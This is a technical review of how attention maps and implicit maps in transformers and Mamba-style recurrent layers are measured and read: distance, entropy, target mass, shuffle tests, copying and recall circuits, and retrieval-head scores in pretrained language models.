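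Raising e to the power of the **row entropy** gives an effective number of positions, which is easier to interpret. Weight spread evenly over eight positions gives 8, wherever they are. A head that attends only to the previous token and one that attends only to a distant key both have an entropy of zero, so *Understanding Self-Attention of Self-Supervised Audio Transformers* (2020) scores each head for spread, vertical lines and diagonal lines. A simple check for vertical lines is to average all the rows and take the entropy of the result. This entropy is low if every row attends to the same token and high if each row attends to its own neighbour, because the weight then falls on a different position each time.

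Of the five measures, only **target mass** uses the right answer, so the researcher must know where that answer is. It is closely related to the retrieval-head score for pretrained models. A high target mass on one prompt can still be a coincidence if the answer happens to be at a distance the layer attends to anyway.

### What an even spread scores

A normalised distance of 0.3 is hard to interpret without a baseline, the score of a map that spreads attention evenly. This baseline depends on which positions each row can attend to. Let x be a row's position in the prompt, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end.

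In a full map, where positions can also read later ones, a share x of the positions lies behind the row at an average distance of x/2. The other 1 − x lies ahead at an average distance of (1 − x)/2. The row's average is therefore $x^2/2 + (1-x)^2/2$, and averaging over all rows gives

$$\int_0^1 \frac{x^2 + (1-x)^2}{2}\,dx = \frac{1}{3}$$

In a causal map, a row can read only what lies behind it, so its average distance is x/2 and the map's is

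$$\int_0^1 \frac{x}{2}\,dx = \frac{1}{4}$$

For a prompt of L tokens the exact values are $(1 - 1/L^2)/3$ and $(1 - 1/L)/4$. Other choices shift the baseline further:

| What is averaged | Even spread | All weight on the first token |
|---|---|---|
| Full map, every row counted equally | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Causal map, every row counted equally | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Causal map with equal entries, rows counted by their totals | 1/3 | – |
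| Last row of a causal map only | 1/2 | about 1 |

The third line applies to implicit maps. If every entry on and below the diagonal is 1, later rows have larger totals. Weighting rows by those totals, which a researcher might do to reduce the influence of near-empty rows, raises the baseline from a quarter to a third.

Speech researchers use a version called diagonality, which has yet another baseline. *On the Usefulness of Self-Attention for Automatic Speech Recognition with Transformers* (2020) introduced it, and *Branchformer* (2022) gives the full formula. A row's score is one minus the ratio of its mean distance to the largest distance available to that row, and the map's score is the average over rows. Evenly spread attention scores 1/2 in a causal map and 5/4 − ln 2, or about 0.56, in a full one, so a diagonality of 0.56 can mean no preference for neighbours.

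Band weight also has a baseline, which short rows inflate. With L = 1,000 and w = 9, the band covers only 1% of the last row but all of the first ten rows. A causal map that spreads attention evenly within each row has a band weight of 5.6% overall.

### Mamba Mean Distance

Ben-Kish and colleagues brought the mean distance to Mamba to find out why it fails on texts much longer than those it trained on. They use only the last row of the implicit map:

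$$\text{Mamba Mean Distance} = \sum_{j \le L} \frac{|W_{Lj}|}{\sum_{k}|W_{Lk}|}\,(L - j)$$

The stated reason is that the last tokens usually matter most and are the first to lose access to the start of the text. Attention spread evenly scores about L/2.

They trained language models of 80 million parameters on texts of various lengths, then averaged the measure over all channels and layers on 100 test examples. The distance grew as the test texts got longer. As a share of the text, however, it fell sharply, so the models were using a shrinking part of their context. (The caption of the plot gives the training length as the divisor, but that is a constant and could not turn a rising curve into a falling one. The main text gives the length of the test text, which fits.)

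The cause is the decay mask, which shrinks as the sum of the step sizes grows. In layers 16 and 17 of the 24-layer Mamba-130M, which have the most far-reaching maps, this sum starts small and grows exponentially with the length of the text. In the other layers it starts large and grows only linearly, but fast decay does little harm there because their maps are diagonal anyway. After training on 2,000-token texts, layer 17 had a dense map at that length, but at 16,000 tokens the entries faded towards the lower rows.

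DeciMamba then uses the measure to choose where to shorten the text. It discards tokens with small step sizes before they reach the layers with the highest mean distance. In a test of finding a five-digit passkey in a long text, the original Mamba-130M succeeded 80% of the time at 16,000 tokens and never at 32,000. With DeciMamba, it succeeded every time at 128,000.

This is good evidence that the layers with long reach limit performance on long texts, but weaker evidence that they perform the lookup. The step sizes in layer 16 marked the passkey's location, which shows that the layer writes the passkey strongly into its state, but not which layer later retrieves it. Ben-Kish and colleagues also varied the layer at which discarding began. Starting at layer 8 failed completely, starting at layer 12 worked best, and with later starts performance fell back towards the original model's. Each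 run discarded tokens from its starting layer through layer 20, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of layer 16 or 17.

Averaging over channels also hides the minority of global channels that Ye and colleagues found within a single layer. Those channels did not cover the whole of a 16,000-token text. LongMamba works on such channels in every layer instead of choosing layers, and it outperformed DeciMamba across Ye and colleagues' benchmarks.

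The order of averaging can matter as much as the channels themselves. The earlier mix has 90 channels with a decay of 0.5 and ten with 0.999. On a 2,000-token text in which every position matches equally well, the mean distance is 1 token in the fast channels and 686 in the slow ones, so averaging the distances over channels gives about 70. Averaging the maps first and then measuring the distance gives about 670, because the slow channels have much larger row totals. Ben-Kish and colleagues average the distances, which gives more weight to the local channels that make up the majority.

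*MS-SSM* instead measures distance on the Jacobian, the matrix of how much each output changes when an input changes slightly, including through the layer's gates and keys. It reports a much higher mean distance for its own model than for Mamba and presents this as a sign of better long-range ability. With the formula as printed, part of that difference could come from entries of opposite sign cancelling in the denominator.

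### Far from the diagonal without a lookup

A long mean distance may also be unrelated to matching. Wei (2026), in *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction*, trained small transformers to judge whether a string such as "id + id * id" is a legal arithmetic expression. The largest, with two layers and about 166,000 parameters, trained on strings of at most 12 tokens and still judged unnested strings of 1,000 tokens perfectly.

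To test whether this model worked by passing information between neighbours, Wei measured a locality score, the mean attention distance divided by the string's length. A diagonal map scores 0 and an evenly spread full map scores 1/3. The model's maps scored between 0.28 and 0.38, so they were clearly not local. The plots showed that a few tokens near the start of the string received almost all the weight in every row. These tokens were attention sinks, so the maps showed neither an even spread nor a search.

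These cases are easy to confuse using this score. For the five tokens of "id + id * id", an even spread scores 0.32, putting all the weight of every row on the first token scores 0.40, and putting it all on the second scores 0.28. The maps concentrate their weight on a few columns, as row entropy would have shown, so Wei is wrong to describe them as slightly more dispersed than uniform. Whatever those columns do for the model, the rows put their weight on the same few positions regardless of content, so the distance is not evidence of content-based retrieval.

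### Same distance, different jobs

In the seven-token prompt k1 v1 k2 v2 k3 v3 q, q repeats one of the three keys, and the correct continuation is that key's value. One attention map might put all the weight in its last row three places back, whichever key q repeats, while another puts it on the value of the queried key.

| Query | Fixed map reads | Distance | Lookup map reads | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
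| q = k1 | v2 | 3 | v1 | 5 |
| q = k2 | v2 | 3 | v2 | 3 |
| q = k3 | v2 | 3 | v3 | 1 |

When q = k2, the two rows are identical, so they score the same on every summary, and both have perfect target mass. When q = k1, the lookup map's weight moves to v1, while the other map's weight stays where it was. When q = k3, the lookup map's weight is one place back. A band of width 1 then contains all of it, and the layer looks like one that only blends neighbours.

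Average distance over the three queries doesn't distinguish the lookup map from the fixed map, because the lookup map's distances of 5, 3 and 1 average 3, which is also the fixed map's distance. Row entropy doesn't distinguish them either, since it is zero for every row of both maps. Target mass does, averaging 1 for the lookup map and 1/3 for the fixed map.

Changing only the query does not rule out a head that reads an offset from the query itself, going back five places for k1, three for k2 and one for k3. If every prompt lists the pairs in the same order, such a head produces the same map as a real lookup. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues, 2026) shows that trained transformers learn to read offsets when the task requires it. It uses two tasks, one where each number specifies how many places the model must go back and another where each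 letter specifies which earlier letter it must match.

Shuffling the pairs distinguishes a lookup from attention at a fixed offset. If the prompt becomes k2 v2 k1 v1 k3 v3 k2, a lookup attends to v2 at its new position, 2. A head that goes three places back for k2 still attends to position 4, which now holds v1. Each pair must stay intact during the shuffle, because both the induction mechanism and Mamba's short convolution rely on each value coming right after its key.

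The test for content-based retrieval is to vary the queried key or, better, shuffle the pairs, and check whether the largest weight moves with the answer. In a recurrent layer, decay will also change the size of the weight, but only the position of the largest weight matters.

### The shuffle test as a score

*Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into definitions based on how a head's scores before softmax change when the vectors it can attend to are rearranged. The head acts positionally if each position keeps its score regardless of which vector is there, and symbolically if each vector keeps its score when it moves.

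A head can meet both definitions only if it scores all earlier positions equally. The researchers also prove that the variance of the scores can't exceed the combined average squared departure from the two definitions, so a head that comes close to meeting both must spread its attention almost evenly.

For real models, they cut the prompt into blocks and record the average attention weight on each. They then swap two blocks and use cosine similarity to compare the weights at those two places before and after the swap. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of positive numbers have the same proportions. Suppose the weights are 0.8 and 0.1 before the swap. If they stay the same after it, the positional score is 1 and the symbolic score is about 0.25. If they become 0.1 and 0.8, the scores are reversed. Two blocks with equal weights before and after the swap give 1 on both scores, so the scores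 should be read alongside row entropy.

The 2026 follow-up tracked entropy for this purpose. Its 12-layer model, with one head per layer, began training with both scores high because its attention was still almost uniform. Accuracy peaked only after the heads had become clearly positional or clearly symbolic. The letter task needed only symbolic heads, but the number task also needed positional heads to find the item. The symbolic heads then carried the result through the later layers, which is called state propagation. Since symbolic heads can do this job, a symbolic score doesn't by itself show that a head does the retrieval.

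The distinction also predicts how well each model handles longer prompts. The letter-matching model stayed above 90% accuracy on sequences of up to 850 tokens, 53 times its training length, while the offset-reading model barely generalised.

The 2025 work applied the scores to Gemma-2-2B, a pretrained language model, using prompts that listed 256 people and their favourite colours. Heads in early layers were mostly positional, and heads in late layers were more symbolic. But symbolic behaviour dominated when the question was about the first person in the list, and positional behaviour gradually took over as the question moved towards the last. A shuffle test could therefore give a misleading result for a head if the question is always about the same place in the list.

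### Two meanings of "diagonal"

A diagonal line means different things in two kinds of plot. In an attention map, each row is a position in one prompt, and a diagonal line means that positions attend to themselves or their neighbours. Some papers treat a diagonal line as a sign of retrieval, but in their plots each row is a separate prompt with the answer in a different place, and the columns show which place the final token attends to. A diagonal line there means that the attention weight moves with the answer, which is what the shuffle test checks.

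For the k1 v1 example, such a plot has three rows, one for each queried key, and three columns, one for each pair. The lookup map produces a diagonal line, from pair 1 in the first row to pair 3 in the last. The fixed map produces a vertical line at pair 2.

Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, made plots like these for every layer of Mistral-7B, a 32-layer transformer. Each prompt contained 50 key-value pairs of random strings and asked for the value of one key. The researchers recorded the average attention from the last token to each pair. Diagonal lines appeared only from about layer 14. Earlier layers had vertical lines at the start or end of the list, regardless of where the answer was. The researchers treat layers 15 to 20 as related to retrieval. The diagonal was also fainter in the middle than at either end,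 so target mass depends on the answer's position even in layers used to retrieve it.

Each layer's plot averages over 32 heads, so retrieval may not start at layer 14. Even in layer 15, only some of the heads showed a diagonal when plotted separately. A single head in an earlier layer with 30% of its weight on the right pair would add less than 1% to that layer's average, and a bright vertical line from the other heads could easily hide that contribution.

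## Reading the maps of models trained to copy and recall

A small model trained on one lookup task is good for testing map reading, because the researcher knows which position holds each answer. In models that have learned their task, the maps often show the lookup clearly. Maps are harder to use for working out why a model failed, or for finding the same mechanism in a large pretrained model.

### A transformer with known roles

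Brösamle (2026), in *Latest Exact Match Attention*, trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on multi-query recall, with every key queried once in random order. Some models used softmax attention, and others used a variant in which each position attends only to the most recent earlier position whose key exactly matches its query, and receives nothing if no key matches.

Every entry in the exact-match maps is 0 or 1, so they are easy to read. They show the induction mechanism. In the first layer, each value attends to the key just before it, and in the second layer, each queried key attends to its value in the list. With 4,096 pairs in the prompt, the second-layer head attended to the right value for 99.8%, 99.6% and 99.4% of queries in three training runs. The models' accuracies on the same prompts differed from these figures by at most 0.02 percentage points, so the maps account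 for nearly all of the performance.

Softmax transformers were harder to train. They had not solved even four-pair prompts after 100,000 steps, so Brösamle started them on two pairs and raised the number in stages. They then answered almost perfectly with the same circuit, but their maps were less tidy. These are the average weights with 4,096 pairs:

| Training run | First layer: weight from a value to the key before it | Second layer: weight from a queried key to its value |
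|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.69 |

The last column gives the target mass. An even spread would give about 0.0001, so even 0.69 is a very strong signal. The first layer's role is harder to recognise from a summary number. If the other 49% of its weight in run 1 were spread evenly over the list, the mean distance for the last value would be about 2,000 tokens, and the head would appear to attend far back even though its role is to attend one token back.

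The circuit also predicts that the exact-match models will give the latest value when a key appears several times with different values, which never happened in training. When each key had four values, these models put 99.6% of their probability on the latest one. The softmax models put 53% there and spread the rest, while the Gated DeltaNet models put only 23% there. The delta rule can overwrite an old value when its key recurs, but training never required the Gated DeltaNet models to use it that way.

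### Why a Mamba failed to copy

Trockman and colleagues trained a small Mamba to copy strings of 50 characters, but its accuracy stopped improving before it had learned the task. To investigate, they looked at its attention maps, which had weight only on the recent past. While copying, the model always needs the character 50 places back, so layers with such a short reach can't fetch it directly.

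For comparison, the researchers trained an eight-layer hybrid with a single softmax head as its fourth layer and Mamba layers elsewhere. It copied even 100-character strings perfectly. The softmax head's map had a sharp line parallel to the diagonal, which linked each position in the copy to the original character to be copied next.

The result on longer strings, where the source is 100 places back, shows that the head doesn't always look back 50 places, although such a head would produce the same line on 50-character strings. The head could find the source by matching the last few characters to their earlier occurrence, as the transformers that Jelassi and colleagues trained appear to do. Or the Mamba layers below it could label each character with its position in the string, and the head could match those labels. Trockman and colleagues think the labels are more likely. Both methods produce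 the same line on random strings, so the map doesn't show which one the head uses. Planting repeated stretches in the strings would distinguish them.

The diagnosis of the failed Mamba has a weakness too, because the maps average over all channels and could hide a few with a long reach. The researchers got better evidence by changing the layers' reach.

### Starting a Mamba layer closer to attention

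One of the two main changes Trockman and colleagues made to a Mamba layer's initial weights was to set the decay close to 1, which makes it slow. Fast decay shrinks both the map's distant entries and the training signal from those positions. A layer that starts with fast decay therefore gets almost no feedback about a useful match 50 places back, so training does little to extend its reach.

The other change concerned the match itself. Suppose the earlier layers have added a label $p_i$ to each character $x_i$ of the original string, and each character in the copy carries the label of the next place. The last character copied so far is then $x_k + p_{k+1}$, and the model needs the original $x_{k+1} + p_{k+1}$. If different characters and labels have nearly perpendicular vectors, and each label has length 1, then

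$$(x_k + p_{k+1}) \cdot (x_{k+1} + p_{k+1}) \approx p_{k+1} \cdot p_{k+1} = 1$$

The labels also have to count for more than the characters in the match. Otherwise $x_k$ in the copy would match the original $x_k$, which is one place too early, as strongly as it matches the correct position.

A Mamba layer multiplies one of these vectors by a matrix $W_C$ and the other by $W_B$ before comparing them, so the content factor for two vectors u and v is $u^\top W_C^\top W_B v$. If the two matrices start out random and independent, even a perfect match between u and v gives a random number. The factor still reflects the match if $W_C^\top W_B$ is close to the identity matrix, which is roughly true when both are the same random matrix. The researchers initialized $W_C$ halfway between $W_B$ and an independent random matrix because earlier work on attention had suggested that the two should be correlated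 but not equal.

They applied this to only the fourth layer of an eight-layer Mamba. After training, that layer's map had a line like the softmax head's, though less sharp. Within a few hundred steps, a four-layer Mamba with the new starting weights learned to copy strings twice its training length with reasonable accuracy. Earlier work had reported tens of thousands of steps.

The maps clearly resembled softmax attention when the task was copying a string in reverse. The resemblance was weaker for multi-query recall, and the maps for sorting were hard to interpret. Yet Mamba sorted better than the softmax hybrid, so a layer can work well even when a person can't easily interpret its map.

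The layer would be plain linear attention if its decay were exactly 1. To test whether the trained layer did more than this, the researchers replaced it with linear attention. Linear attention with queries and keys of length 32 performed fairly close to a Mamba layer with a state size of 32. Lengthening the queries and keys to 1,024 barely helped, while doubling Mamba's state size to 64 improved performance on longer strings substantially. Training had therefore made the layer better suited to copying than the linear attention it started near.

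### Which changes mattered

To separate the effects, Trockman and colleagues trained 24-layer models with every combination of four changes, using ten random seeds. The other two changes were a step size near 1 and a short convolution that starts out passing each token through unchanged. They trained the models on 50-character strings and tested them on lengths that included 100 and 300 characters.

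| Change to the starting weights | Mamba-1 | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Decay near 1 | The only significant gain | Similar gain |
| Correlated C and B weights | Tiny effect | Gain alone, larger with slow decay |
| Convolution that passes tokens through | Somewhat harmful | Large further gain, often reaching 100% |

The step size made no apparent difference in Mamba-1. The researchers suggest that Mamba-2 responds differently because it has several heads and no linear projections after its convolution.

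Slow decay helped both architectures, which supports the diagnosis that the failed model's reach was too short. The second change has weaker support because it made little difference in Mamba-1. Perhaps training can align C and B by itself once the model can reach distant positions.

The new starting weights also let the models use more of their memory. Starting from them, a Mamba-2 with a state size of 32 copied about as well as one with the usual weights and a state size of 512, so capacity was not what had limited the usual models.

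Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, reached a similar conclusion without changing the starting weights. In more than 3,000 experiments, they found that Mamba learns to copy and recall only within a narrow range of learning rates, while transformers tolerate a wide range. Width also mattered. A 12-layer Mamba with vectors of length 1,024 scored 0% on copying. Doubling the number of layers raised this to 16%, but lengthening the vectors to 1,408 instead, for the same number of parameters, raised it to 100%.

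A map that reaches only the recent past may come from one unsuccessful training run, so it is poor evidence of what the architecture can do. Okpekpe and Orvieto suspect that decay causes the training instability. DeltaNet, whose updates don't necessarily shrink old entries, was the only recurrent design they tested that trained about as reliably as a transformer.

### Layer 31 of a pretrained Mamba

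Trockman and colleagues then looked for layers with this structure in a 48-layer Mamba trained on ordinary text. For each layer, they built a 12-layer student and copied that layer's weights into all 12 of the student's layers. They then trained the 48 students to copy strings.

Some students learned much more easily than others, especially the one built from layer 31. In the pretrained model, that layer's average decay mask was almost all ones, and its C and B weights were correlated. On a 26-character test string, its map had a line below the diagonal, as did the map of the hybrid's softmax head. Some of the other layers only mixed each token with its neighbours.

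This shows that pretraining on text can produce the structure the researchers had built by hand, and that a layer with this structure is a good starting point for learning to copy. It doesn't show that layer 31 retrieves anything in the original model. The students kept training after they received the weights, so they may have learned the lookup then. They also had 12 copies of the layer, which could have learned different functions, such as labelling places and matching labels. The original model has only one layer 31, and its input has already passed through some thirty layers. Slow decay and aligned weights could be useful there for many purposes.

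A direct test would disturb layer 31 in the original model while it copies a string. In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ran this kind of experiment on what appears to be the same model, a 48-layer Mamba with 370 million parameters, but with a different task. Their prompts named three friends, said that two of them gave something away, and left the model to name the third as the recipient. The researchers replaced what every layer received from earlier tokens with activations from a different prompt, then restored layers one at a time, choosing whichever helped most, until accuracy reached about 90%.

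Layers 39 and 15 were in every set of restored layers, and layer 39 was always chosen first. Layer 31 may still have a role in copying, since picking out the unrepeated name is a different problem. But these results show that the best layer to start a copying model from need not be the most important one when the same pretrained model has to retrieve a name.

### The recall circuit inside one Mamba layer

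Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also found that the convolution in layer 39 moves each name one position forward before the state stores it. Koren and colleagues explain what such a shift can achieve. They worked out how a single simplified Mamba layer, with no decay, gate or nonlinearity, can perform associative recall:

1. The convolution gives each position a vector with two halves, one for the previous token and one for the current token.
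2. B reads only the previous token, which becomes the key. C reads only the current token, which becomes the query.
3. The state stores each two-part vector under its key.
4. When a query arrives, the state returns the vector stored under the matching key, and the output projection keeps the half that holds the value.

With perpendicular token vectors, this gives the same map as the earlier A 6 B 3 A example, but without the decay. The final A puts a weight of 1 on the 6 and 0 on every other token.

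To check whether trained layers use this circuit, Koren and colleagues multiplied the weight matrices together into two combined ones. Rotating the vectors in one weight matrix and undoing the rotation in the next changes the individual weights, but not the combined matrices or what the layer does. In a trained linear model, one combined matrix matched the current token only against the token before each stored position, and the other passed on only the token at the stored position. Both results agree with the proposed circuit.

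The implicit maps of trained layers had the same pattern as the ideal map, but with some noise. Translating the layer's state back into vocabulary terms recovered a table of the facts in the prompt.

One Mamba layer can also recall in another way. The simplified layer fails completely without its convolution, but when Okpekpe and Orvieto removed the convolution from a full one-layer Mamba, its accuracy fell only from 99% to 98%. Without the convolution, the layer computes each key from the token at that position alone, so the final A in A 6 B 3 A naturally matches the first A rather than the 6 after it. Without decay, the layer's output would not depend on the order of the earlier tokens, so the decays must carry the information about which value followed which key. An implicit map takes the decays as given, so the layer could recall almost perfectly while its map put little weight on the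 position of the answer.

### Why compression makes the map noisy

The ideal circuit needs vectors with as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens, because an N-dimensional space can hold at most N mutually perpendicular directions. A trained model has to fit thousands of tokens into far fewer dimensions, so their vectors overlap slightly. A query for B then matches the key for B with a strength of about 1, but it also matches every other key weakly, positively or negatively, and these accidental matches are the noise in the map.

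The overlaps are small, since the dot product of two random vectors of length 1 is typically about $1/\sqrt{N}$, or 0.09 when N = 128. But they add up in a long prompt. With 1,000 facts, the 999 wrong values would receive a total absolute weight of about 70, against 1 for the right value, so target mass would be only 1.4%. The right position would still have by far the largest single weight, because the largest accidental match would be around 0.3.

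The model can answer correctly anyway, because most of the noise cancels out. Each wrong fact adds a small random multiple of its value to the output, and that value overlaps only slightly with any particular word. For a word that isn't the answer, the score is a sum of many tiny positive and negative errors. Koren and colleagues estimate the size σ of the total error and the probability p of a correct answer as

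$$\sigma^2 \approx \frac{F}{ND} + \frac{1}{D}, \qquad p \approx \Phi\left(\frac{1}{\sigma} - \sqrt{2\ln V}\right)$$

for a prompt with F facts and one query. Here D is the length of the token vectors, N is the state size, V is the number of words in the vocabulary, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The first term comes from the other facts, and the second from the overlap between the right value and other words. A larger vocabulary gives more words the chance to beat the right one by accident, but the highest of V random scores grows very slowly with V. This is why the memory a model needs depends only logarithmically on vocabulary size.

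In the example with 1,000 facts and N = 128, suppose the vocabulary has 8,192 words and D = 512. The formula then predicts 99.96% accuracy, despite the target mass of 1.4%. If D falls to 128, the predicted accuracy drops to about 33%, but the noise in the map stays the same because it depends on the keys and queries, and so only on N. A map can therefore peak in the right place, with the same target mass, in a model that usually gives the wrong answer.

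These figures are for a linear layer. Full Mamba layers followed the same curve, but only after Koren and colleagues fitted a constant to the results. They also used only the best of several training runs for each model size, so the law describes what a layer can store, and a typical run may do worse. In pretrained Mamba-2 models, they found only the general trend that recall gets worse as the number of facts grows.

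Small stray weights don't always cancel, so a faint background in a map that is harmless in one kind of layer can badly hurt retrieval in another. Brösamle also trained models with stick-breaking attention, which works backwards from the query and gives each position a share of the remaining weight. Three models trained on eight pairs scored 0%, 23% and 9% with 4,096 pairs, because thousands of wrong keys each received a small share, leaving too little for the right one. When Brösamle set every share below 0.1 to zero, without retraining, all three models scored above 90%.

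Compression also affects the search for a single retrieval layer. In the simplified models that Koren and colleagues trained, accuracy depended on the state size multiplied by the number of layers. One layer with a state size of 12, two with 6, three with 4 and four with 3 all scored about 38% on the same task. This would be expected if every layer did part of the lookup and their errors averaged out. In such a model, each layer's map would be noisier than that of a single layer with a larger state.

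## Retrieval heads in pretrained language models

Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer that many of these studies use, has 32 layers with 32 heads each. Fewer than 50 of its 1,024 heads retrieve by the usual count, and averaging a layer's attention maps can easily hide them. Researchers therefore score heads in pretrained models one at a time.

### Counting copied tokens

The usual score comes from *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024). It uses the needle-in-a-haystack test, where the model repeats a planted sentence. At each step of the answer, a head counts as copying the new token if its largest attention weight falls on a position that lies inside the planted sentence and holds that same token. The score is the share of the sentence that the head copies:

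$$\text{retrieval score} = \frac{\text{needle tokens the head copies}}{\text{tokens in the needle}}$$

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues average each head's score over about 600 tests, covering three needles, 20 text lengths and ten needle positions, and call any head with an average above 0.1 a retrieval head. Because the needle moves, a head that always attends to the same position or the same distance back can't score consistently, so the method already does much of what the shuffle test does.

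Across four model families, 3% to 6% of heads passed the threshold, while 45% to 73% scored zero. Masking the 50 highest-scoring heads brought every model's needle score below 50 out of 100, and masking 50 random heads lowered it much less. The same heads also remain retrieval heads after later training. Head scores in a base model and in its chat or long-context versions had a correlation above 0.8, compared with less than 0.1 between models from different families.

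The copy condition is strict, however. It counts only a head's largest attention weight, so a head with 40% of its weight on the right token and 45% on the first token of the text gets no credit. The head must also attend most to the exact token that the model then writes.

### Retrieval without copying

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, object that the copy condition misses heads that retrieve by meaning, for example when the answer paraphrases the passage. Their alternative measures how much attention the question pays to the relevant passages. If q is the set of positions in the question and G the set of positions in those passages, a head's score is

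$$\text{QRscore} = \frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{i \in q}\,\sum_{j \in G} A_{ij}$$

This score is target mass with whole passages as the target, averaged over the rows of the question. The researcher has to know which passages are relevant, but not the answer. Seventy examples from a test of chat assistants' long-term memory were enough to pick out the heads.

In Llama-3.1-8B, only 8 of the top 32 heads by the query-focused score were also in the top 32 by the copy score. Masking the 32 query-focused heads made the model fail the needle test almost completely, while masking the 32 copying heads hurt it much less. This is strong evidence against the copy score, because that score is defined by the needle test. Perhaps the query-focused heads find the passage while the model reads the question, and the copying heads depend on that result, but the experiment doesn't test this.

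Both scores ignore what a head does with the text it reads. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, multiply each attention weight by the effect of the resulting output on the correct next token y:

$$\phi_{ij} = A_{ij}\; u_y^\top W_O\, v_j$$

$W_O$ is the head's output matrix, and $u_y$ is the direction in the residual stream that raises the model's score for y. The method sums these contributions over the needle and subtracts the contribution of ordinary text of the same length. In the paper's example, the model must answer "Yuki" from a text about the Eiffel Tower. One head puts 30% of its attention weight on "Eiffel Tower" but adds nothing to the score for "Yuki", while another puts only 8% there and adds a lot.

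On questions that share few words with the relevant passage, Qwen3-8B's answers scored 0.401 for overlap with the correct ones. Disabling the top 50 heads by the new score reduced overlap to 0.000, while disabling the top 50 copying heads reduced it to 0.292. Disabling heads chosen by attention weights alone, with the same comparison to ordinary text, reduced it to 0.148, so some of the improvement came from that comparison. In Gemma-3-27B, the attention-only version reduced performance more than the full one, so including the output doesn't help in every model.

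Which heads count as retrieval heads depends heavily on the score used to find them. Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, compared a score based on where a head's largest attention weight falls just before the answer with one based on attention from the answer's tokens back to the needle. In Qwen2.5-7B, the two lists had only 22% of their combined heads in common. When Bayram masked the 87 heads that the first score found in OLMo-2-7B, accuracy on the needle test fell from 100% to zero, while masking 87 random heads had no effect. This shows that the list contains heads the model needs, but the model may need others too, so masking can't settle which list is right.

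A fixed list of retrieval heads also averages over changes from one token to the next. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, applied the copy condition separately at each step of Llama-3.1-8B's answers. About 13 heads met it at a typical step, but 238 met it at least once. Of the heads that met it at either of two consecutive steps, only 28% met it at both. A head with a low average score may therefore still be the one that retrieves a particular word.

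### Training and using these heads

*DySCO* (Ye, Zhang et al., 2026) tracks the query-focused heads of Qwen3-8B while the model traces a path through a long list of links. As the list grew, the model's accuracy on a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. At most steps, the heads still ranked the correct link among the top 5%, but the total weight they gave it fell sharply. Target mass can therefore drop in a long prompt even when a head still locates the right position, and the rank of that position is a better measure of whether it does. The researchers then made every head attend more to the tokens that these few heads had picked out, which improved results on two long-text benchmarks by up to 25% in relative terms, without any training.

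Other researchers use retrieval heads to rank passages. *Query-focused and Memory-aware Reranker for Long Context Processing* (Li, Li et al., 2026) ranks passages by the attention they receive from 16 heads of a 4-billion-parameter model. Without further training, the top three passages contained 50.3% of the relevant ones on average. Training the model to rank with those heads raised this to 56.6%, compared with 53.7% for a 32-billion-parameter model that reasons in words before ranking. *Re3Rank* (Yan, Murawaki et al., 2026) uses only two heads. Its system writes out its reasoning about the question, then measures attention from that reasoning to each passage. At the same model size, it beat the 16-head ranker by 3.1 points on a standard ranking measure. One possible reason is that a question alone may not contain enough information for a head to match, but the two systems were also trained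 differently.

Training can strengthen the heads themselves. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, trained models to prefer their own answers to those of a copy with its retrieval heads masked. Llama-3.1-8B's average on a long-text benchmark rose from 46.4 to 48.7 at 128,000 tokens. Masking the same number of other heads in the copy gave 47.2, so roughly a third of the gain didn't depend on choosing retrieval heads. Qwen3-8B gained only 0.9 points, and masking random heads worked slightly better for it. Ma and Okazaki's explanation is that retrieval is spread over more heads in Qwen3, so the masked copy can still answer fairly well and the model has less to learn from the contrast.

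Head width also affects retrieval. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) trained 3-billion-parameter models that differed only in the number and width of the heads in their full-attention layers. The model with 32 narrow heads per layer scored 35.9 on a long-text retrieval benchmark, and the model with eight heads, each four times as wide, scored 50.9. Both had about the same number of retrieval heads, so those heads made up a larger share of the attention parameters in the wide-head model.

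Tokui and colleagues froze the attention matrices in smaller models and trained everything else on long texts. The models with the widest heads still improved by 7.4 points, while those with the narrowest didn't improve. The frozen heads must have been receiving better inputs from the rest of the network, so a head's ability to retrieve depends partly on components outside it.

### Gather heads and aggregate heads

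All these scores treat heads one at a time. Bick and colleagues argue that retrieval in pretrained models takes at least two heads working in sequence. One of their tests gives the model a list with lines such as "institute:0" and "scallops:84" and then asks for the value of "scallops". They describe the lookup as follows:

1. A gather head condenses each segment of the text into its last token. At the line break after "scallops:84", it reads the whole line, so the vector at the line break now holds both the key and the value.
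2. In a later layer, an aggregate head looks back from the end of the prompt at all the line breaks. It puts the most weight on the one whose line matches the question and copies the stored information into the final position.

This resembles the induction mechanism, except that the earlier head summarises a whole segment instead of copying a single token.

A gather head's map has a short horizontal bar at the end of each segment, running from the diagonal back to the segment's first token. For example, if a line break attends equally to all five tokens in its line, including itself, the mean distance is 2 and a band of width 4 contains all the attention weight. The head is local by any measure of distance, like the step back in the induction mechanism. An aggregate head's map, by contrast, has a few isolated spots in its bottom row, one per segment, and the brightest is on the segment that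 holds the answer.

The usual scores can fail to detect even the aggregate head, because it attends to the line break and not to the "84" itself. Its target mass on "84" would be close to zero. Its copy score would also be zero, since the token with the most attention is a line break and the model outputs a number.

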